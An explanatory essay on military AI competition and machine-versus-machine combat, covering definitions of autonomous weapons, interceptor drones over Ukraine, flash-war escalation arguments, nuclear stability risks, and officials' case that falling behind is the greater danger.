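# Military AI arms races and machine-versus-machine combat

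## What an AI arms race and machine-versus-machine combat are

Military AI is software that armed forces use in weapons, surveillance, planning or command to do tasks once thought to need human intelligence. The United States, China, Russia and several smaller states are competing to field it, and officials and journalists often call this competition an AI arms race. Strictly, an arms race is an abnormally fast military build-up in which rivals drive each other's growth, and analysts disagree about whether the competition over AI qualifies. Machine-versus-machine combat is fighting in which uncrewed or automated systems attack each other, whether or not people operate them remotely. It already happens over Ukraine, where small interceptor drones chase and destroy the Shahed-type drones that Russia launches. Shahed-type drones are one-way attack drones, meaning they destroy themselves when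 they strike their targets.

### One interceptor under three degrees of control

The same interceptor can fly under very different degrees of human control. In the simplest arrangement, a pilot on the ground watches the camera feed and steers the drone into the Shahed. Software may steady the drone, but the pilot finds, chooses and hits the target.

A newer Ukrainian interceptor, made by MaXon Systems, requires much less work from its operator. According to *Next-generation interceptors*, by Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, the operator follows targets in real time, picks one and gives the command to engage. The system then guides the drone to the spot, identifies the enemy aircraft and attacks it. It gets its target tracks from Ukraine's radar network, and nobody pilots the drone by hand on the way to the target area, according to UNITED24 Media. The ministry says 95% of the whole cycle is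 automated. The remaining 5% includes the choice of target, which the usual definitions depend on.

If the operator launches the same drone with an instruction to patrol a stretch of sky and attack any Shahed that enters it, nobody picks the particular aircraft or approves the attack. The interceptor is then an autonomous weapon, which is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action.

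Much of the debate takes its terms from the U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), which governs such weapons in the American forces. The department counts a weapon as autonomous if, after activation, it "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". A semi-autonomous weapon may track the target, time the shot and home in by itself, but it engages only the individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. The MaXon interceptor is therefore semi-autonomous by the department's definition, although the ministry wrote in a headline that it takes down Shaheds "autonomously". A specific group can be a particular flight of enemy aircraft but not a model of aircraft, so a weapon instructed to attack "any Shahed" would count as autonomous.

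A second set of terms describes whether the human is in, on or out of the loop. A person in the loop must approve each attack, either by steering the weapon as a pilot or by giving the command as an operator. A person on the loop can stop an attack that the machine has begun on its own. The Pentagon calls such a machine an operator-supervised autonomous weapon. A person out of the loop has no part in the attack once the weapon is activated. For the patrolling interceptor, the human is on the loop if somebody is watching it with a working link and a way to call it off, and out of the loop otherwise.

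The power to stop an attack is useful only if there is enough time to use it. Faster Russian drones can cut the reaction time of Ukraine's mobile fire groups from about a minute to as little as six seconds, according to Katola (2026), in *Ukraine's new interceptor drone moves toward mass production after first kills*. Six seconds may be enough to fire a gun at something already in view, but it is very little time to notice that a machine has picked the wrong target, make sure, and intervene. At machine speed, meaning a pace of action too fast for a person to follow and correct, a human on the loop is effectively out of the loop.

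An outsider cannot always tell from a weapon's hardware how much control its operator has. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* gives the example of the Altius, a drone from the American company Anduril that can carry out an entire mission by itself. Anduril has marketed it with an operator "on the loop", but the company's chief executive said in 2023 that the operator still makes the final call on each target. An army that owns the drone could change that by giving different orders.

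American policy would not necessarily prevent machine-versus-machine combat. No rule requires a human in the loop, although officials and commentators often cite one, as the political scientist and former Pentagon official Michael Horowitz pointed out (Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*). A Pentagon directive instead requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Most autonomous weapons also need approval from senior officials before development and again before fielding. Supervised systems are exempt from this review if they defend bases or crewed ships against sudden attacks and fire at objects rather than people. In 2026 the White House gave the Pentagon 90 days to review and update the directive.

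On 4 September 2026, a United Nations expert group adopted by consensus a characterization of lethal autonomous weapons, which Aurel Sari analyses in EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). It covers weapons and technical components that, working together, are "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" without intervention by a human operator, resulting in loss of life. 128 countries agreed to the text, according to Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026).

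The chair of the Geneva group, in a session transcribed by the United Nations, distinguished a formation that people have identified from a class of objects within which the machine chooses its targets. The Pentagon makes the same distinction. But the Pentagon's definition depends on how a weapon is intended to operate, while the chair told delegates that what matters is what a system is capable of doing. An interceptor whose software could pick its own targets, but whose owners intend it only for approved attacks, might therefore be semi-autonomous under the Pentagon's definition and autonomous under the Geneva group's. If the interceptor could only ever hit uncrewed aircraft, the Geneva text's wording about loss of life might exclude it, so a good deal of machine-versus-machine combat may fall outside the text. Sari also raises the concern that the text, read literally, could cover a radar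 merely because its data can feed an autonomous weapon.

In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Autonomous Weapons Debate (Still) Has a Definition Problem* (2026), Horowitz and Lauren Kahn classify software that recommends targets to commanders as a decision support system. They argue that it is not a weapon, because people decide whether to act on its advice and then pass the target to whoever operates the weapon. Such software can still influence a war through the people who listen to its advice.

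### Three kinds of fight between machines

People use "machines fighting machines" for at least three things, and only one of them involves machines that choose whom to fight.

Remotely operated machines can attack each other while people make all the decisions. According to Militarnyi's *Vampire Bomber Drone Fends Off Attack by Four Russian Interceptor Drones* (2026), a Ukrainian bomber drone called the Vampire fended off four Russian interceptors that attacked it at the same time. The interceptors were first-person-view drones, which a pilot flies using the image from an onboard camera. No one was aboard any of the five aircraft, so a fight like this can end with only machines lost.

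Some drones guide themselves in the last seconds of an attack, which engineers call terminal guidance. Jamming or terrain can cut the pilot's radio link at this stage, so designers give the drone software to complete the attack without it. According to Just Security, earlier versions of the Switchblade 600, an American one-way attack drone, could pursue a selected target after losing contact, and operators handed over control only for the final dive. Terminal guidance makes a drone harder to jam and still leaves the decision to attack with a person.

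The remaining kind is a contest between automated forces that choose targets and respond to each other. For example, one side might patrol a border with interceptors while the other flies drones instructed to attack whatever fires on them. If an interceptor mistakes a surveillance aircraft for a Shahed attack drone and fires on it, the other side's drones could return fire, and more interceptors could launch in reply. Every step would follow rules written months earlier, without a new order from anyone. The feared result is a "flash war", in which automated forces react to each other and suddenly escalate the fighting before people can intervene.

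Some of the conditions for a flash war exist. In February 2025, Russia deployed the V2U, a drone that, according to Just Security, can reportedly find, select and attack targets without an operator. But a flash war also requires an opponent whose automated forces respond to such a weapon, and whose response triggers the next move. Footage of one piloted drone ramming another is not evidence of that kind of exchange.

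### From ship defences to the open letter

Self-guiding weapons predate most of the concern about them. Horowitz and Kahn begin their history in 1916 with a light-chasing "electric dog", whose inventor, John Hays Hammond Jr., promised that the same principle would steer boats and torpedoes to their targets. In the 1980s the United States fielded the Patriot missile system and the Navy's close-in guns, which could detect and fire at incoming threats faster than any human. These systems were automated because a crew that waited to approve each shot at an incoming missile could be too late, and their automation was limited to defending a small space around a ship or a base. Israel's Harpy, from the early 1990s, was an attack weapon that found and destroyed enemy radar emitters. According to Just Security, it was arguably an autonomous weapon under the Pentagon's present definition.

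The Pentagon issued its first directive on autonomy in weapons in 2012. A year later, the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms, began the talks that led to the 2026 text, according to the Belfer Center's *Code, Command, and Conflict*.

An open letter from prominent AI and robotics researchers gave the concern its present form in 2015. They wrote that humanity had to choose between starting a global AI arms race and preventing one, and warned that if any major military power pushed ahead with AI weapons, "a global arms race is virtually inevitable". Scharre's *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021), which quotes the letter, observes that both sides of the argument were soon using the phrase "arms race". The researchers had used it to argue for restraint, but by 2020 the US Air Force's acquisition chief, Will Roper, was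 using it to argue for moving faster, warning of the risks of falling behind in a "digital arms race with China". In 2017, between these two warnings, the Pentagon set up Project Maven to bring machine learning into its intelligence work, and China published a national plan for AI that included its military use.

### Why rivals might automate against their own wishes

The usual explanation for the letter's prediction that one country's weapons program would make everyone else's inevitable is the security dilemma. The political scientist Robert Jervis described it in 1978, writing that many of the things a state does to increase its security "decrease the security of others". The others respond, and the state that moved first may end up no safer than before.

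Scharre takes up a refinement by another political scientist, Charles Glaser, who argued that making a rival less secure harms a state only through the rival's response, and may even deter an attack. Depending on that response, a state may do better to hold back, or to arm even though its rivals will follow. One of Scharre's examples of a bad outcome is poison gas in the First World War. Fear of French research helped spur the German program, and both armies then suffered gas attacks that gave neither much advantage.

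With autonomy, the dilemma concerns speed. Robert Work, then US deputy secretary of defense, asked how America should respond if its competitors' machines made decisions, "even if they're bad", faster than its own mixed teams of people and machines. A general might think the automated decisions are worse but still feel unable to wait for better ones. If both sides reason this way, both remove people from the decisions, and neither gains the speed advantage it wanted.

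Whether an AI arms race is merely wasteful or also dangerous depends on escalation, which is an intended or unintended rise in the intensity or scope of a conflict. Escalation is most serious between nuclear powers. Strategic stability is a balance in which no side feels pressed to strike first, even in a crisis, so war can still happen, but only if someone deliberately wants it.

The balance depends largely on second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a nuclear attack. If two states could each destroy the other's arsenal by firing first, both would have a reason to fire in a crisis, even if both wanted peace, because waiting might mean losing their own arsenals. Missiles on submarines and mobile launchers remove that reason, since an attacker cannot count on finding them all.

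Horowitz's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* describes several ways AI could raise the risk of nuclear war. Algorithms that combine data from drones and undersea sensors might track the launchers and submarines that are supposed to stay hidden. A government that doubted its ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack could then feel pressure to use its weapons early. If AI made conventional warfare faster, leaders might also be tempted to launch on warning of an attack, or to give local commanders authority to launch.

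Software could also mislead the people who watch for an attack. In 1983 a Soviet early-warning system falsely showed American missiles on their way, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a malfunction. That system used no machine learning, but one that does could also raise a false alarm. An officer might believe it because of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output over one's own better judgment or evidence.

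Horowitz expects states that doubt their second-strike capability to take more risks with AI in their nuclear forces than states that are confident in it. He concedes that there is still too little evidence to test this empirically.

### Four views and five questions

Views on where the competition leads fall roughly into four camps. One holds that the pursuit of speed will make war too fast for people to control. Another thinks falling behind is the greater danger, because a state that lags may lose a war or fail to deter one. Sceptics deny that there is an arms race and expect armies to adopt AI slowly and carefully, because armies want weapons that work. The most hopeful camp thinks that fights between machines could kill fewer people and even help to restrain war.

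Much of the disagreement comes down to five questions:

- How far has combat between machines already come, and how much of it do people still direct?
- Do AI systems escalate conflicts when people let them make military decisions or advise on them?
- Does a state give away a military lead by stopping to test its weapons, or can it lose the lead through haste?
- How long does such a lead last before rivals copy it or find a counter?
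- Can rivals agree on limits, and would either side be able to tell if the other broke them?

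## The view that competition will push war beyond human control

On the most pessimistic of the four views, a flash war could happen without anyone wanting one, because officers on each side automate a little more in response to the other until their forces react to each other faster than any person can follow. The main proponents are Paul Scharre, an analyst at the Center for a New American Security in Washington; Jürgen Altmann and Frank Sauer, two German academics who belong to the International Committee for Robot Arms Control; and James Johnson, who studies nuclear strategy. Michael Horowitz discussed similar issues in "When Speed Kills" (2019), focusing on how autonomous weapons speed up operations and reduce human control over battlefield choices, according to GovAI's *Michael C. Horowitz on When Speed Kills*. He has since put more weight on the reasons armies have to be careful.

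In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, Scharre thinks armies could fall into an "arms race in speed". He denies that military AI is an arms race in the strict sense, but borrows a looser meaning from biology, where predator and prey can each evolve to run faster because the other does, and neither gains on the other.

### The race in speed

A remotely piloted drone has to wait for its signal to reach the pilot, for the pilot to think, and for the answer to come back. A drone that decides for itself avoids this delay. Altmann and Sauer, in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability* (2017), expect this to give it a clear tactical advantage over a remotely controlled opponent. Scharre, in a paper in the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs' *The Militarization of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), finds a hint of the same advantage in the computer game Dota 2, where AI players beat people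 while commanding exactly the same units. He attributes their success to faster information processing and better coordination.

Once one army has this advantage, its rival has to decide whether to match it. In March 2016 Robert Work, the US deputy defense secretary, said the United States would delegate lethal authority only for "things that go faster than human reaction time", such as cyber or electronic warfare. But he conceded that a competitor "more willing to delegate authority to machines" might force the Pentagon to reconsider, according to Altmann and Sauer.

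Two armies deciding whether to automate can face a prisoner's dilemma. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) gives a payoff table for the race to build AI that matches people at every mental task, and the same numbers can illustrate a military race for speed. If both armies keep people in the loop, each gets 3. If only one automates, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. If both automate, each gets 2. Each army does better by automating whatever the other does (4 instead of 3, or 2 instead of 0), so both automate and get 2 when they could have had 3.

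Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think the table is wrong about the race they discuss, and it may be wrong about speed too. Suppose the risk of an accidental war reduced the value of automating alone to 2.5. An army would then prefer to hold back if it trusted its rival to do the same, and would automate only if it feared the rival was about to. So the race for speed is not inevitable, but two armies that distrust each other could still end up in it.

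If militaries hand fast decisions to machines, people keep only the decisions that can wait. Altmann and Sauer expect these to be general oversight and cases in which a few seconds of radio delay and a few minutes of thought would not lose the fight. Software written beforehand would handle the rest. Ships and bases already defend themselves this way against incoming missiles, within a small space and for a short time. Scharre worries that the same arrangement could spread to whole areas of a war. By the time political leaders' orders arrived, their forces would already have taken further action, and the leaders might find it hard to limit or end the fighting.

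Some Chinese scholars call this a battlefield "singularity", the point at which the pace of combat outruns human decision-making. Scharre cites a 2016 article by Chen Hanghui of the Nanjing Army Command College. The American term is "hyperwar", which retired general John Allen and technology entrepreneur Amir Husain used in a naval magazine in 2017. Both terms describe a kind of war that these writers expect but no army has yet fought.

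Speed would cause trouble even if the software worked perfectly, because people are poor at predicting what they will want in a crisis. During the Cuban Missile Crisis, American leaders decided that they would attack if the Soviets shot down a reconnaissance plane over Cuba. When the Soviets did, the leaders changed their minds. Scharre argues that an autonomous system acts on the decision its owners made in advance, so a machine given the Americans' first decision would have attacked.

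### Two systems that have never met

An army can test its own weapons thoroughly and still not know how they will behave against the enemy's, because the enemy keeps its software secret and the two sides cannot rehearse together. Scharre compares this with self-driving cars. By 2019 Waymo had driven more than 10 million miles on public roads and was simulating another 10 million every day. Armies have almost no data from real wartime conditions, and simulations cover only what their designers think to include.

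Altmann and Sauer describe how a first encounter between two opposing drone swarms could go wrong. The swarms patrol close to each other during a severe political crisis. (In October 2016, before they wrote this, the Pentagon had flown a swarm of 103 small drones that could make decisions collectively.) Either swarm could destroy the other within seconds by attacking first, so each side programs its drones to fire before they are lost. Then one drone's software mistakes a glint of sunlight in its camera feed for a rocket flame and orders a "counter-attack".

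Only this first shot has to be a mistake. The other swarm really is under attack, and its software responds as its designers intended.

*A Stable Nuclear Future* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) distinguishes accidental from inadvertent escalation. Accidental escalation is an act that a state did not intend, for example because a machine malfunctioned. Inadvertent escalation is an act that a state intended without knowing that it crossed a line the other side cared about. The shot at the sunlight would be accidental, and the programmed reply could be inadvertent if it hit something that the other government had privately decided to go to war over.

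Interactions between algorithms have already gotten out of control in civilian life. In April 2011 two booksellers on Amazon were using software to set their prices, and the two programs' reactions to each other drove the price of an out-of-print biology textbook up to $23.7 million. One of the sellers eventually noticed and stepped in, and no harm was done because nobody had bought the book. The programs took weeks to reach that price, but two swarms might leave only seconds for someone to notice a problem.

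Altmann and Sauer write that these escalatory mechanisms would not take effect against an enemy without autonomous weapons.

### How quickly an exchange could grow

Whether a mistaken shot starts a battle depends largely on how many shots it provokes. Suppose each side's software takes two seconds to answer a shot and fires *k* shots in reply, on average. One mistaken shot brings *k* shots in reply, those bring *k* × *k*, and the *n*th round of replies contains *k* to the power *n*.

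With *k* = 1.5, the tenth exchange comes twenty seconds after the mistake and involves about 58 shots, bringing the total to about 170. If the two sides started with 1,000 shots between them, they would run out in roughly half a minute. With *k* = 0.8, the tenth exchange averages a tenth of a shot, so the fight has almost certainly stopped by then. The whole incident averages five shots, including the first.

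| Exchange | Seconds after first shot | Shots if *k* = 1.5 | Shots if *k* = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1.5 | 0.8 |
| 5 | 10 | 7.6 | 0.33 |
| 10 | 20 | 58 | 0.11 |
| 15 | 30 | 438 | 0.04 |

The dividing line is at *k* = 1, and a small change in circumstances could move a force across it. If software fires two shots for every shot it detects, and it detects three shots in four, *k* is 1.5. If it detects only two in five, perhaps because of fog, *k* falls to 0.8.

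If the two sides have different values of *k*, the product of the two determines whether the shooting grows or dies out. Between a force with a *k* of 0.8 and a copy of itself, it would die out. Against an opponent with a *k* of 1.5, the product is 1.2, so the shooting grows by a fifth with every pair of exchanges. To make the fight die out, the cautious side would have to lower its own *k* below about 0.67, a threshold it could calculate only if it knew the enemy's *k*. An army could therefore measure its own software perfectly and still not know whether the two sides' systems would be stable together, which is a simple version of Altmann and Sauer's point about testing.

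The condition for growth does not depend on speed. If every reply had to wait five minutes for an officer's approval, a *k* of 1.5 would still produce 58 shots in the tenth exchange, but only after fifty minutes. That is enough time for somebody to telephone the other side, find out about the sunlight and order a ceasefire. People make a difference because they can lower *k* during the fight, but at two seconds per reply they don't have time to do so.

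Real fights would not follow the formula for long, because forces run out of ammunition and targets, and commanders can program limits. Missiles and drones also take time to fly, so a two-second reply is realistic only between forces very near each other, or in cyberspace, where an attack can take effect around the world in seconds. Nobody has measured *k* for any real pair of armed forces, and wargames are the nearest substitute.

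### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

Most writers on flash war take their main example from the stock market. On 6 May 2010 American share prices fell by nearly 10% within minutes. Scharre attributes the crash to brittle trading algorithms, high-frequency trading, an already unstable market, and people who exploited how predictably the algorithms behaved. High-frequency traders buy and sell in millionths of a second, while a blink takes about a tenth of a second.

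Two years later, an algorithm at a single firm, Knight Capital, began making mistaken trades at a rate of $2.6 million a second. Within 45 minutes the firm had lost $460 million, more than all its assets. The accident did not require any interaction between rival algorithms. Knight's staff had every reason to stop the program but were far too slow.

Regulators limit the damage from flash crashes, rather than trying to make them impossible, by using circuit breakers, which automatically halt trading for a set period if a price moves too quickly. The halt gives people time to find out what is happening, and it applies to everyone at once, so no trader loses by waiting. Altmann and Sauer credit circuit breakers with preventing further avalanches on 6 May. Exchanges have used them heavily since, with more than 1,200 triggered around the world on one day in 2015.

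War has no regulator that can make both sides pause. As Scharre puts it, there are "no referees to call time out in war", so states would have to build circuit breakers into their own forces. An army that paused its fire could not be sure that the enemy would pause too, and it might lose the battle by pausing. The side that was winning might not want to pause at all.

War also differs from trading in ways that make it look safer. Trading firms constantly connect their algorithms to strangers' algorithms to make money. Armies do not let their weapons exchange fire with foreign forces in peacetime, and they usually restrict who may fire and at what. Most weapons also take time to reach their targets, while a sell order takes effect almost instantly. The crash is good evidence that algorithms can together produce outcomes that none of their owners wanted, but much weaker evidence about how often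 armies would let that happen.

### When military automation got it wrong

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot missile battery shot down a British Royal Air Force plane, killing its pilot and navigator. Patriots later shot down an American plane, killing the pilot. Accounts differ on how much control people had. Jennifer Spindel, who wrote the introduction to the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs collection, says that in the first case the Patriot was operating in an automated mode, in which it can launch without human action. Scharre writes in the same collection that people were in the loop both times and failed to stop the accidents. He treats the deaths as a warning about automation bias.

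If Scharre is right, a person in the loop is a weak safeguard when that person has little time and trusts the machine. The errors occurred even though the Patriot had a fairly narrow job, defending against aircraft and missiles, and American forces had used it since the 1980s.

The Patriot cases are less informative about AI. The 2003 missile system did not rely on modern machine learning, which might have recognized the planes correctly or might have failed in some new way. The accidents also did not escalate, because the victims were on the same side as the battery and no automated system returned fire. In the example above, they would count as two mistaken first shots with *k* equal to zero.

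The Soviet false alarm of September 1983 was potentially far worse. Oko, the satellite warning system, reported five intercontinental missiles after its sensors picked up sunlight reflecting off cloud tops. Stanislav Petrov judged the alarm to be a malfunction. He thought five was a strangely small number of missiles to start a nuclear war with.

Petrov knew roughly how a real attack would look, which the system did not take into account. That is a strong argument for keeping people between the sensors and the weapons. Oko did not use machine learning, however, so the incident does not settle whether a machine-learning system would do worse than Petrov. Spindel suggests that an AI system might also have marked five missiles as an anomaly for people to investigate. But developers would have to train such a system on simulated attacks, as Horowitz points out in *Artificial Intelligence and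 the Future of Strategic Stability*, because there are no real ones.

The incident was also further from war than it may seem. If Petrov had passed on the alarm, his superiors would still have had to decide whether to launch. No American system was reacting to the Soviet one, so this was not the start of a flash war.

The episode does illustrate the value of time. The United States and the Soviet Union both had several false alarms during the Cold War, including one that began when somebody accidentally fed training tapes into a warning system. Each time, Altmann and Sauer write, people double-checked and found the mistake. They had time to do this because ballistic missiles took 10 to 30 minutes to arrive and bombers took hours.

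### From a fast conventional war to a nuclear one

Fast conventional fighting could put pressure on nuclear forces even if those forces didn't use AI. According to Sullivan, in *NTI Seminar*, Horowitz said that fighting at machine speed can allow a country to win faster but can also make it lose faster. A nuclear-armed government might fear that a conventional war would be over, and its leaders perhaps dead, before it could make a reasoned decision about using its nuclear weapons.

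It could prepare for this by adopting launch on warning, which means firing its own missiles after sensors report an attack but before the enemy's warheads land. It could also delegate launch authority, so that lower-ranking officers can fire under agreed conditions without a new order from the top. Either policy makes it harder for an enemy to win by striking first. But a government that launches on warning cannot wait for an explosion to confirm that the alarm is real, and a missile can arrive in as little as eight minutes. Delegation increases the number of people who could start a nuclear war by mistake. Horowitz adds that people in a hurry tend to rely on snap judgments when they ought to deliberate.

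Governments took these steps long before modern AI. American presidents from Eisenhower to Reagan delegated launch authority in various circumstances, according to *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025). The Soviet Union went further with a system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand. Once someone switched it on, it used radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors to look for signs of a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it found them and could not communicate with the leadership, it would pass launch authority to a lower-ranking officer in a protected bunker, who would make the final decision. Experts still disagree about exactly how the system worked and whether the Soviets ever fully deployed it.

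A second route involves weapons and command systems that serve both conventional and nuclear forces. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Johnson gives the example of a drone swarm that attacks air defences in a conventional campaign. If those defences also protect nuclear missiles, the defender may think the missiles are the real target and feel it must launch them before they are destroyed. He applies the same reasoning to submarines. Even if the United States programmed underwater drones to threaten only China's conventionally armed submarines, Chinese commanders might still fear for their small fleet of nuclear-armed ones.

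Johnson reports that some experts doubt drones can find such submarines, because their sensors may not detect a deeply submerged vessel, their batteries run down and the ocean is very large. He replies that a government that merely believed its submarines were in danger could act just as rashly as one whose submarines really were. That is plausible, but it makes the argument hard to test, since the danger depends on what Chinese commanders think. Johnson himself says a better understanding of Chinese thinking is necessary.

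Faster weapons, shorter decision times and the mixing of nuclear with conventional forces all have older causes. He thinks AI strengthens these trends, but that they would probably have developed without it. Hypersonic missiles, for instance, already create uncertainty about their targets and whether they carry nuclear warheads.

A government might even automate its nuclear forces to frighten an opponent. A threat to start a nuclear war is hard to believe when the other side can retaliate, because carrying it out would be suicidal, but a machine programmed to launch would do so regardless. Schwartz and Horowitz tested this idea on British members of parliament and two samples of the British public. Respondents read about a future Russian invasion of Estonia, with different versions of a Russian threat against countries that helped the Estonians. All three samples gave some evidence that an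 automated launch system made a threat more credible or more effective, although the results were inconsistent. Members of the public also thought that automation made accidental nuclear use more likely, while the politicians did not. Because these are opinions about an imaginary crisis, they are better evidence of why a leader might be tempted to automate than of what would happen afterward.

Several governments have promised to keep people in control of nuclear launches. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) doubt that every nuclear power would keep to such a limit. They think weaker states that are losing ground would be the most drawn to automation.

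AI could also slow a crisis down. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green expect that good automation could process warning data sooner and more reliably, giving leaders more time to think. They also know of no war that started by accident, although accidents have often raised tensions. However, that record comes from a period when people usually had minutes or hours to find the mistake.

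## The view that falling behind is the greater danger

Some officials worry more about losing a war than about starting one by accident. They expect rivals to automate regardless of what other countries do, and they think a country that held back would be easier to attack and likelier to lose. The best-known expression of this worry is Robert Work's question about how America should respond if a rival's machines made faster but worse decisions. Scharre's *Army of None* quotes the question's opening words, "If our competitors go to Terminators". General Paul Selva, then vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, called the problem the Terminator conundrum.

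### Can faster decisions win if they are worse?

A force that makes worse decisions can still come out ahead by making them faster, if bad decisions do little enough harm. Suppose an automated force makes ten decisions a minute and gets six of them right, while a team of people and machines makes one a minute and gets it right 95% of the time. Count each good decision as a gain of 1. If each bad decision is a loss of 1, the automated force gains 2 a minute and the team gains 0.9. If each bad decision is a loss of 2, the automated force loses 2 a minute while the team still gains 0.85. The two do equally well when the loss from a bad decision is about 1.3 times the gain from a good one.

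In missile defence a bad decision usually only wastes a shot, although the Patriot accidents in Iraq were terrible exceptions. Firing on a neutral aircraft in a crisis could do harm that far outweighs the benefit of any good shot. A government could therefore answer Work's question differently for different tasks, as Work himself did.

He was willing to let machines defend against attacks too fast for people to handle. In a December 2015 speech (CNAS, 2015), he gave the example of Israel's Iron Dome, a missile defence system that works out which incoming rockets will land on open ground and does not intercept them.

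He favored teams of people and machines for most other work. He predicted that authoritarian governments would move toward total automation because they see people as the weak link, as the Soviets had when they planned a fully automated system to find and strike targets. He thought Americans working with machines would beat them. He based this partly on chess, where two amateurs with three personal computers had defeated both grandmasters and machines in 2005. Chess programs are now so strong that a human partner adds little, so this evidence is weaker than it was.

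Frank Kendall, the Pentagon's top weapons buyer, worried that Work was too optimistic. In August 2016 he warned that the United States might hobble itself by insisting on human control if its adversaries let their robots fire on their own (Hurst, 2016, *Should US Unleash War Robots?*). Army leaders replied that they feared robots without a human in the loop would shoot civilians.

Work had already conceded that a rival might force the Pentagon to reconsider, though he told Scharre that this would happen only if Americans fighting at human speed were also "at an operational disadvantage". HotAir's *Coming soon to a battlefield* (2019) later quoted him as saying, more bluntly, that people could not keep pace with war at machine speed and that "you've got to delegate to machines".

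He was already comfortable with a good deal of autonomy. In Brussels in 2016 he promised that Americans would always make the decisions on lethal force, "period. End of story" (Work, in *Remarks by Deputy Secretary Work on Third Offset Strategy*). Yet he told Scharre that he saw no problem with a weapon that searches an area and picks its own targets, as long as commanders had judged the risk of hitting the wrong thing acceptable. In his view, the person who launches the weapon and specifies the type of target has made the decision. The Pentagon's directive would count the same weapon as autonomous, so two officials could both promise human control but mean quite different weapons.

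Larry Schuette, research director at the Office of Naval Research, saw little military need for autonomous weapons, but he doubted that opposition to them would last once a war began. He told Scharre that the US Navy had spent the 1920s and 1930s saying it would never wage unrestricted submarine warfare, in which submarines sink merchant ships without warning. The Navy ordered it four and a half hours after the attack on Pearl Harbor. Schuette expected Americans to be "violently opposed" to robotic hunter-killers "until we decide we can't live without them". If he is right, a country that refuses to work on such weapons in peacetime may end up using them anyway, with less time to test them.

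### Jamming

Jamming gives armies a more immediate reason to automate. A remotely piloted drone usually needs a radio link, and an enemy can make it useless by jamming the signal. Work said that Russian forces in eastern Ukraine were jamming satellite navigation signals, which made Ukrainian drones "drop out of the sky". The Pentagon was modifying some of its bombs to work without GPS. A decade later, developers are building drones that stay on their targets despite jamming, according to NDTV's *Ukraine Bets On Battlefield AI As The Race For Weapons Autonomy Intensifies*, an Associated Press story from April 2026.

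The amount of autonomy that jamming justifies depends on when the drone loses its link to the pilot. If the pilot has already chosen a target, the drone needs only terminal guidance to hit it. If the link fails earlier, the drone can turn back or look for a target by itself. Scharre expects this choice to be one of the first hard ones for countries that build uncrewed combat aircraft, because an army that orders its drones to turn back may give up a valuable advantage.

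Militaries also have ways to avoid the choice. In Ukraine, both sides control some drones through long fibre-optic cables, which carry the pilot's signal where radio cannot.

### Too few soldiers

Ukraine has around a million people in its armed forces but is still short of troops at the front. It is trying to fill the gap with ground robots, according to Hunder in *Ukraine's defense AI chief predicts 'new paradigm' of warfare*, a 2026 Reuters interview. President Volodymyr Zelenskyy said these robots had supported more than 20,000 missions in three months, including supply runs, medical evacuations and direct combat. He said one successful attack had involved no human soldiers.

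A robot that carries ammunition to a trench can save a life even if someone is steering it. But remote control does much less to reduce the number of soldiers an army needs, because that requires one person to control several machines. In 2015 Robert Work talked of replacing several operators per drone with one mission commander for a whole swarm.

The saving reduces human control. If one person supervises ten drones and takes fifteen seconds to check each proposed attack, and all ten drones find targets at once, the last drone waits two and a half minutes for a decision, and its target may be gone by then. The supervisor could check less carefully, approve attacks in batches, or let the drones attack unless told to stop. Each of these options makes the army more efficient by giving the supervisor less say in each attack.

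### Cheap mass

Pete Hegseth, the US defense secretary, compares cheap drones to the English longbow. He named a Pentagon drone project after the 1415 Battle of Agincourt, where an outnumbered English army with longbows beat a French force in armour. He argued that mass-produced drones could likewise defeat expensive older weapons. Vincent (2026) points out in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that France eventually won the Hundred Years' War.

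In a hypothetical attack, the attacker sends 100 drones that cost $50,000 each, and the defender shoots down each one with a $1 million missile. The attacker has spent $5 million and the defender $100 million. The defender may still be right to fire if each drone would otherwise destroy a $20 million radar, but it can't afford to do this every night. If it has only 80 missiles ready, 20 drones will get through, regardless of what the missiles cost.

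A defender that switches to interceptor drones can spend less than the attacker. If each drone costs $5,000 and every kill takes two, stopping the raid costs $1 million, a fifth of what the attacker spent. The low cost of mass attacks is therefore a good argument against relying on expensive missiles, but it doesn't show that attackers will generally win.

It isn't directly an argument for autonomous weapons either, since people can pilot cheap drones. It becomes one when an army wants to fly more drones at once than it has pilots.

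### Strength that a rival can see

Work wanted a lead mainly to prevent a war. In Brussels he said that a war between two great powers was the worst thing that could happen, and that he wanted "overmatching capabilities" to make the chance of one "infinitesimally small". His method was an offset strategy, using technology and new ways of fighting to make up for an enemy's advantages, such as larger numbers. He thought it wrong for democracies to keep the huge standing armies they would otherwise need.

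Work counted two earlier offsets as successes. In the 1950s the United States threatened to answer a Soviet attack with battlefield nuclear weapons. The threat stopped being believable once the Soviets had a comparable nuclear arsenal, so the Pentagon turned to precise conventional weapons, and in 1977 it held a big demonstration called Assault Breaker. By 1984, he said, the Soviet general staff had concluded that it could not achieve its aims in a conventional war. He wanted AI and autonomy to drive a third offset aimed at deterrence by denial, which means convincing an enemy that an attack would fail.

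The history fits Work's theory without proving it. The Soviet Union never invaded Western Europe, which we would expect if the offsets deterred it, but also if it never intended to invade.

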